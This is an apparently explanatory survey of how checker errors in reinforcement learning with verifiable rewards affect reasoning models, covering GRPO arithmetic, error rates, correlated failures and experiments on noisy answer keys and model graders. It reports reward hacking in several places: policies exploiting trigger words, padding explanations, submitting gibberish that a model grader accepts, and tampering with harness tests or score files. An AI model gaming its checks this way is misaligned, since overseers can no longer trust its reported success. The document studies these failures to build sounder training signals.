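# Which external checkers give reasoning models independent training signal

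## What a checker does in training, and what would make its signal independent

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Developers first train the model to predict text, then improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a *checker* scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model in training is called the *policy*, and the checker's score is the reward. Many papers call the checker a "verifier". It can be a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, a set of tests for code, a proof checker, a physics simulator, a human rater or a second language model.

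In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of each output instead of a model trained on human preferences. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reward takes little compute and needs no human annotation. Many researchers have also assumed that a policy could not easily game it.

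Training depends heavily on that assumption because only the checker adds information that the policy did not already have. The policy supplies the attempts, and the update rule does arithmetic on their scores. If the checker goes wrong on the same problems as the policy, training reinforces the policy's mistakes. If the policy can learn to produce outputs that the checker wrongly accepts, training pushes it to produce more of them.

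### One round of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks a round of training into four steps. The policy samples a group of outputs for one problem. The checker scores each output. A normalisation step compares each score with the others in the group, and a gradient step raises the probability of outputs that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it.

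The comparison within the group comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Let $\mu$ be the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An output with reward $R$ then has the *advantage*

$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Take a group of eight, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and suppose the checker accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted output gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. (Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on update rules, counts this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

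If the checker also accepts a third output, which is wrong, the mean score rises to 0.375 and all three accepted outputs get an advantage of +1.29. That is a quarter less than the two correct outputs would have received without the mistake. If the checker instead rejects one of the two correct outputs, the other gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same penalty as the six wrong outputs. When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, whether the policy solved the problem every time or never.

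In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO gives every token of an output that output's advantage, so a lucky guess and a sound derivation with the same score get the same advantage. The formula doesn't depend on whether an output is correct. GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out, including outputs it accepts by mistake.

### Error rates

The *true reward* is the score the designer meant to give, as opposed to the score the checker gave. The two can differ in either direction. In a *false acceptance* the checker rewards a wrong output; in a *false rejection* it refuses a correct one. Write $a$ for the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts and $r$ for the share of correct outputs that it rejects. A correct output then earns the reward with probability $1 - r$ and a wrong one with probability $a$, and the gap between them is

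$$J = 1 - a - r$$

This quantity is Youden's index. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a negative $J$ means the checker is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a right one.

Gupta and Joshi report measured error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so $J$ = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J$ = 0.502. With the language model, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is about half what an error-free checker would give.

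Rad and colleagues show that when a checker's errors are random, the sign of $J$ determines whether the policy improves, drifts or gets worse. Their calculation assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. But real checkers fail on particular problems and particular kinds of output, and a single average cannot show either pattern.

### Where the errors enter

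Gupta and Joshi place checker errors at four points in the loop, including the reference answer, the extraction of the model's answer, and the checker itself. The reference answer can be wrong or incomplete. If a key lists only one of two valid solutions, for instance, even a flawless comparison gives the wrong score. Extraction can fail because software has to find the final answer in a long piece of reasoning and put it in a standard form, and a program that compares strings of characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The checker itself can have gaps. For example, a test suite may never try an empty input, or a *model grader* (a language model that scores another model's output) may approve an empty response.

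Finally, the signal can lose its independence if the policy has access to the system that produces it. A policy that writes and runs code often works in the same environment as the *harness*, the software that runs the checker, feeds it the policy's output and records the reward. If the policy can edit the tests or the file that holds the score, it can earn the reward without solving the problem. This is an extreme form of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the intended task.

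A label such as "proof checker" or "unit tests" describes only one of these four points. Two training runs can use the same checking program, but one may have a more trustworthy reward because its answer key is cleaner or its harness is better protected.

### Do the checker's misses fall where the policy errs?

A checker can be independent of the policy in two senses. The first is statistical: the checker does not tend to miss errors on the same problems where the current policy tends to make them. *Shared errors* are cases where the policy is wrong and the checker misses the error, when these occur more often than they would by chance.

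Software engineers faced the question of independence in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and a system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. They expected this to improve reliability because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and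 compared their outputs with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. In the experiment there were 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

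Some of the causes were misunderstandings that several programmers happened to share. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Attending the same university does not explain the pattern, because each common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

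The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Dependence between versions reduced the benefit of redundancy but did not remove it, since Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that in the same data, systems taking the majority of three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions.

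*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses a simple model to explain how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. Give each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the proportion of possible programmers whose program would fail on it. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Across all inputs, the chance of joint failure is the average of $\theta(x)^2$, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input was hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

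Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that different methods produce, each method with its own difficulties:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across problems. The covariance is positive when both find the same problems hard. It can be negative if each does well on the problems the other finds hard, and then both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

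A checker is more like a fault-finding method than a second copy of the program, so results about combining such methods apply to it. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) model the chance that a method overlooks a given fault. Applying one method twice is never more effective than it would be if the two applications missed faults independently, and it is less effective whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Two different methods can be more effective together than independence would predict.

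For a policy and its checker, let $\theta_A$ be the policy's error rate on a problem and $\theta_B$ the chance that the checker misses an error the policy makes there. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard:

| Problems | Policy is wrong | Checker misses an error | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard half | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 10% | 5% |

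Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that 3% of outputs are wrong and accepted. The true figure is 5%, and the 2-point difference is the covariance. If the checker rejects no correct answers, 70% of outputs are correct and rewarded, so wrong answers make up 5/75, or 6.7%, of rewarded outputs, rather than the 3/73, or 4.1%, implied by the averages. All of these wrong answers are on hard problems, where one rewarded output in six is wrong. If the checker instead missed 20% of errors on easy problems and none on hard ones, only 1% of outputs would be wrong and accepted.

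The example also shows how an audit can mislead. Testing this checker on equal numbers of wrong answers to easy and hard problems gives $a$ = 10%. But the checker accepts five of every thirty wrong answers the policy itself produces, so $a$ is 16.7%. The false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the policy, so studying shared errors requires measuring it on that policy's own answers. Real checker errors cluster by problem, as Xin found in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), though varying difficulty alone can produce some of that clustering.

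### Can training steer the policy towards the misses?

The other meaning of "independent" is adversarial. A covariance describes the outputs that a policy produces now, and training exists to change those outputs.

A checker could be perfect except that it accepts any output containing a certain odd phrase. If the policy writes the phrase in one output out of 10,000, equally often on easy and hard problems, the covariance is zero and $a$ is tiny. An audit of 1,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of missing the phrase. But a training run with 20,000 groups of eight draws 160,000 outputs, and about 16 of them will contain it. On a problem where the other seven outputs fail, the one with the phrase gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The update makes the phrase more likely, so it earns reward more often. As it spreads, $a$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls to zero,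 even though the checker hasn't changed. Once all eight outputs in a group contain the phrase, they all score 1, so every advantage is zero and the reward no longer corrects the policy.

An *exploitable error* is a false acceptance of this sort that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The error has to depend on something in the output, since a policy cannot learn to cause random errors. The policy also has to happen to sample an output that triggers the error, because in Rad and colleagues' analysis, training cannot create a kind of output that the policy has no chance of sampling. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can stall it or wreck the policy.

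A checker can also fail the statistical test and pass the adversarial one. Suppose an answer key has wrong entries, mostly on hard problems, that happen to match the policy's usual mistakes. The key and the policy then share many errors, but the policy doesn't learn a trick that works across problems, and the damage stays roughly proportional to the number of wrong entries.

Much of the early writing on RLVR assumed the adversarial property. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write that tying the reward to ground truth effectively eliminates reward hacking: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." Gupta and Joshi note that the paper on PRIME, a training method, calls exact matching against an answer key unhackable.

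Srivastava and Aggarwal later qualify the claim, warning that a policy will aggressively exploit gaps in an incomplete test suite. A compiler checks whether a program is well formed, and a proof checker determines whether a proof establishes a *formal statement*, a claim written in a proof language such as Lean. Neither checks whether the program does what the user asked for or whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. So the claim could be true of the compiler and the proof checker, and a policy could still profit from a missing test or from write access to the harness.

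## Which checker mistakes a model learns to exploit

Researchers test how a checker's mistakes affect training by taking a task they can score exactly, such as arithmetic, and adding a known kind of mistake to the reward. They still measure the policy with the exact score, so they can compare the reward it earned with how well it actually did.

### Random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They flipped the test suite's results at chosen rates and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on the first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

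| Wrong outputs accepted ($a$) | Correct outputs rejected ($r$) | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The policy improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when $J$ was zero and collapsed when $J$ was negative, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that random errors with a positive $J$ only slow training, so that at $J$ = 0.5 the policy needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The experiment did not settle this, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when those with random errors were still behind.

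At $J$ = 0.3, false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do. One reason is the normalisation step, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, this makes a correct output's average advantage exceed a wrong one's by $J/\sigma$. When 12.8% of outputs are correct, a checker that only makes false rejections accepts about 4% of outputs, so $\sigma$ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. A checker that only makes false acceptances accepts 74%, so $\sigma$ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68.

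The same theory predicts the opposite order late in training, when few wrong outputs remain. The order also doesn't hold in every experiment. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained the open model OLMo3-7B on arithmetic. The model scored 93.5% when the checker made no errors, 87.4% when it accepted half of wrong answers, and 80.0% when it rejected half of correct answers at random.

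Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), as reported by Gupta and Joshi, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which left $J$ at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4, which should only have slowed learning.

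How the errors are distributed within a group of outputs also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The best reward on held-out problems was 0.900 with no errors, 0.891 when they reversed the test results for a whole group 10% of the time, and 0.864 when they reversed those for single outputs at the same rate, though the last figure comes from only two runs. Reversing whole groups 20% of the time left results late in training within a point of the error-free runs, though the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points.

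Reversing the checker's verdict on every output in a group does little harm because it exactly reverses every advantage. Two outputs at +1.73 and six at −0.58 become two at −1.73 and six at +0.58. If this happens 20% of the time, the average update is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, in the same direction. Reversing the verdict on just one output also changes the other seven advantages, because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. In both cases, Plesner and colleagues drew new random reversals each time a problem came up, so the mistakes tended to cancel over training. Mistakes don't cancel this way when a real checker consistently misjudges the same kind of output.

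They also replaced the program that runs the tests with a language model that predicts whether each test would pass. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each. The two checkers differ in the number and the pattern of their mistakes, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

### Errors with a trigger

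Egashira and colleagues gave policies sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and then added a flaw to an exact checker: it also accepted any output containing a chosen word. Qwen3-1.7B started at 20.6% and reached 85.6% with the exact checker. The flaw led to three different outcomes:

- **Collapse.** When the word was "python", the policy ended at 0.6%. It had learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result.
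- **Plateau.** When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%. The policy opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly. But once nearly every output earned the reward, there was nothing left to learn from.
- **No exploitation.** When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, training was nearly normal. A wrong output with the word then earns 0.5 on average, which is below the group's average once the policy solves more than half the problems.

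Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by two properties of the trigger. One is how often the policy writes it before training. The other is its *conditional advantage*: take the outputs that contain the trigger, work out the advantage an exact checker would give each, and average them. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are right more often than the policy's other attempts. They tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

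| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To solve the sum using the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To solve the sum using the phrase |

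Frequency matters because, in Rad and colleagues' analysis, the most common of several accepted kinds of output tends to crowd out the rest, and the update depends only on whether the checker accepts an output. Correct solving therefore crowds out a rare trigger that goes with wrong answers. A common trigger of this kind can crowd out correct solving, which becomes less frequent as the trigger spreads. A trigger that goes with right answers spreads even if it is rare, because the policy picks it up while learning the task. It does less damage, since the policy keeps the skill it had when the rewards stopped varying.

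Gupta and Joshi summarize this by saying that the damage follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product reflects that both factors are needed, but it predicts the size of the damage only loosely. Its absolute value is about twice as large for "to the result" as for "reason step by", yet the damage was far smaller for "to the result".

A checker's initial error rate is also a poor guide to how much its mistakes will harm training. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a set distance of the right one. Egashira and colleagues then kept only the upper or lower half of that range. Either change reduced the number of false acceptances at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed its estimates in one direction. The harm also depends on what the policy tends to write. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote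 "python", so the flaw involving that word did not harm it.

False rejections tied to a trigger did much less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid the trigger. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words.

### Wrong labels copied from the policy

A wrong entry in an answer key gives the model no trick to reuse on other problems, but it can match a mistake the model already tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026) tested this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* by collecting wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting them in the answer key, and training the same model against that key.

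Zhu and Kang ran the most direct test of shared error. On each altered problem, the checker accepted the policy's own mistake and rejected the right answer. The policy lost an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the labels were wrong. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, reaching 9.8 points when all were wrong. They found no error rate low enough to be harmless.

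The policy earned 149% more reward during training on the wrong labels than on correct ones, even though the run with wrong labels was worse. Its final accuracy was no higher than that of a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Labels that don't match the policy's mistakes can also do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

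Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half the labels wrong. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data. One of them, forward correction, was designed for noisy rewards, and they gave it the true error rates. It failed because it rescales the reward as if errors were equally likely on every problem, and the error rates don't identify which labels are wrong. On a mislabelled problem, the policy's usual mistake is always rewarded and the right answer never is, so the rescaled update still reinforces the mistake.

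Human errors in an answer key did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals.

### Lenient checkers and strict ones

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) imitates the shortcuts engineers take when they build a checker. The model's task is to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. The system decides from ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can list every smallest set of features that settles a decision and score exactly how well an explanation cites them.

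They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact score and against seven degraded versions of it. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. Where a cell has two values, each comes from a separate run.

| Checker used in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extras | 0.667, 0.639 |
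| Rewards the share of needed features cited, with no penalty for extras | 0.692 |
| Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Has an outdated copy of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.865 |

The policy padded its explanations to exploit the two checkers that ignore extra features. In one example, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. One of these checkers gave the trained policy a score of 0.940, but the policy's true score was 0.667. The checker that looked only at the decision accepted almost everything from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. Random misreading weakened the training signal. The remaining three checkers did little harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly,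 and GRPO's advantages depend mainly on rank.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each checker's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two prepared explanations. Damage grew with this error multiplied by the share of steps that gave any signal. When this product was equal, checkers that score too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that score too harshly. The group took the measurements behind this relation after the runs had finished, so the relation fits the runs but did not predict them.

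The group then repeated the work with different software and a second model. Leniency was again more harmful, by a factor of 3.2, although the margin of error was wide, from 1.0 to 10.5. The checker that rewards citing enough features lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The group tested several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

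### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training on a faulty checker makes a policy worse while its reward improves. They assume a fixed checker that never rejects a correct output. Let $p$ be the share of outputs it accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. The policy is then correct with probability $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change, correctness falls while reward rises when

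$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

Suppose the checker's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Reward rises by ten points, but outputs that are both accepted and correct fall from 45% to 42% of all outputs.

The wrong share $q$ grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions of parameter change that make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, respectively, more likely. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. It can also be negative, and then it holds the errors back. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so it promotes accepted errors more when they are already common. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that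 a harmful trigger needs to be frequent at the start.

Moya and colleagues also prove that accepted errors cannot be detected from the training record alone. Suppose the same checker is used in two cases, and everything it accepts is correct in the first but some of it is wrong in the second. The rewards are identical, so the updates and resulting policies are too, and no monitoring program could tell the records apart. Someone who notices that a rewarded output is blank can detect the error, but only by using knowledge that did not come from the checker.

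### The dispute over random rewards

A benchmark with known answers supplies such knowledge, but a higher benchmark score does not prove that the checker taught the policy anything. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have $J$ = 0 and carry no information about which answers are right. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards.

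Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** Training algorithms usually cap how far one update can change the probability of a token. Shao and colleagues argue that this cap strengthens what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in code.
- **Contamination.** In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues argue that the model had seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
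- **Model strength.** Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026), calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to carry a learning signal. They attribute the gains to how strong the model already is, and they found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that a Llama model also benefited from uninformative rewards on two kinds of task, even though it rarely reasoned in code. This complicates the first explanation, but the dispute is unresolved because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings.

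Under all three, a fair test of a checker uses problems newer than the model and compares the gain with that from random rewards or rewards for format alone. The problems should be newer because the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the model's release. Mislabelled data can also make these comparisons less reliable. Zhu and Kang re-checked the answers that *Spurious Rewards* used as wrong labels and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because those labels were actually correct.

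### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. Errors tied to particular problems, like those in Zhu and Kang's answer key, reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

However, the evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Few of the trained policies have more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks are mathematical, and several central results each come from a single run. Llama collapsed at a level of random error that Qwen withstood, which suggests that thresholds measured on Qwen may not carry over to other models. Qwen2.5-Math also appears to be familiar with MATH-500, which casts doubt on results that use both. This doubt applies less to Zhu and Kang's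 finding than to most, because two of their five benchmarks, AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, came out after the model.

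## Matching answers against a key

The most common checker in mathematical training is a program that extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with a stored one. It suits large training sets because each problem needs only a short stored answer. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) counts about 1.2 million distinct problems in sixteen open collections for RLVR.

### From solution to verdict

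The program first extracts the answer, usually from a box that the policy is prompted to put around it. It then normalises the answer by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces. Finally, it tests whether the result is equivalent to the key. The runs in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) use the simplest test, which requires the two normalised strings to be identical.

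Suppose the key holds 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5. A string comparison fails unless normalisation has turned one form into the other. A numeric comparison succeeds only if the program can read "1/2" as a number. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a rule that compares values only when both answers are plain numbers. Symbolic algebra software can subtract one answer from the other and test for zero. This also works for formulas, but the software has to parse both answers first.

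In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical value and counted how many rewrites each of four checkers accepted. Xin tested each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Exact match, then numeric comparison, then symbolic algebra | 87.3% |
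| Math-Verify (Hugging Face's library), reading the typesetting language LaTeX | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% |

The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites involving fractions and decimals, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Most failures had more trivial causes. Both versions of Math-Verify accepted 1/2 in LaTeX but rejected it when a full stop followed. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX version's failures. Real outputs don't contain these variants in the same proportions, so the percentages don't estimate how often correct answers are rejected in training.

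Xin also found that the three-stage checker accepts some wrong answers because it treats numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. A policy could exploit this by estimating large answers, but getting within 0.01% usually takes most of the work of solving the problem.

### Correct answers that the rules reject

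In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured errors on answers that models wrote. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets and collected 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample.

Three rule-based checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on the strongest model's answers, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accepted matched the key. Their recall, the share of matching answers they accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93, so the false rejection rate $r$ averaged 7% to 14%. On general-science questions, recall was 0.35 to 0.58, so the checkers rejected 42% to 65% of matching answers. Precision here measures only agreement with the key, so an answer that matches a wrong key counts as correct.

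Recall was also lower for stronger models. Stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers, which can be written correctly in more ways. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the key gives the number of ways to choose four items from $n$, and the model writes $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. In another, the key is π/4 and the model answers 45°. Suppose a checker rejects 2% of correct whole numbers and 20% of correct formulas. If formulas grow from 10% to 40% of the policy's correct answers, with whole numbers making up the rest, $r$ rises from 3.8% to 9.2% with no change in the checker.

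This comparison is between different models, but a single policy can also adapt to its checker during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to add a box to its answer because Math-Verify looked for one. False rejections still hurt training, however. In an audit they cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and correcting such rejections raised a trained policy's average score from 51.82 to 54.46.

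### Eight verdicts on one problem

The mistakes also cluster by problem. In the study of GRPO groups mentioned earlier, Xin sampled eight outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 24,998 problems and scored them with four rule-based configurations, ranging from exact string matching to one that converts fractions and percentages and ignores the order of a set. Xin calculated the correlation $\rho$ between errors in the same group. It is zero if an error on one output gives no information about the other seven, and one if the checker is always either right on all eight or wrong on all eight.

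The result was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. A formula from survey sampling, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers, converts this into an effective number of independent verdicts:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} = 1.70$$

Larger groups barely help. With 64 outputs the figure is 1.86, and it can never exceed 1/0.53, or 1.89.

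The correlation was near zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.09 for those with stray spaces, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The correlations probably differ because a stray space can appear in some outputs and not others, while a problem whose answer contains a square root usually gets a square root in all eight outputs.

Differences in difficulty between problems could produce much of the clustering on their own, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Suppose a checker misjudges 55% of outputs on one problem in ten and none on the rest, and its errors on any one problem are independent. The correlation across all groups is then 0.52, almost the measured value. Xin did not try to separate this effect from the effect of answer form. Xin also calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the stored answers, without human labels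 showing which verdicts were wrong, so some of the clustering may come from the policy's errors instead of the checker's.

Adding more checkers to a vote doesn't remove the clustering, because all eight outputs in a group answer the same problem, are checked against the same key and tend to take the same form. If the key is wrong, every checker that reads it will be wrong on all eight. Xin's four configurations also behaved much alike, and switching between any two changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. A checker that can read more forms would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could still cluster.

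False rejections are fairly harmless for training when they cover a whole group of outputs. If the checker rejects eight correct outputs to a problem, all eight advantages are zero and the policy just learns nothing from that problem. But if the checker accepts one correct form of the answer and rejects another in the same group, training pushes the policy towards the accepted form.

### Adding a model to the rules

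A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, so it should accept many of the correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues tested this with a hybrid checker that applies rules first, then uses a model to check only the answers they reject.

They began with a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On answers the rules had rejected, its precision averaged 0.68 and its recall 0.49. They then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, which raised precision to 0.73 and recall to 0.62.

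Next they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets, using different checkers. The first two rows below give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the middle column, the additional model is the original 1.5B model for DeepScaleR and general-verifier, a separately developed checker, for the other two datasets.

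| Training data | Rules alone | Rules plus another model | Rules plus the fine-tuned 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned checker jumped after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o's scores for the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the checker accepted as correct. Accuracy then collapsed, which the table understates because it shows each run's best checkpoint. On the science data, even the best checkpoint scored below the untrained model's 36.4.

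Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and improved on the rules. Huang and colleagues instead point to the reasoning that most model checkers write before their verdict, which an odd input can steer. They submitted thirteen kinds of fake answer for 471 problems. The fine-tuned 1.5B checker accepted 29.5% of empty symbols, while xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without reasoning, accepted 0.2%. In a training run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

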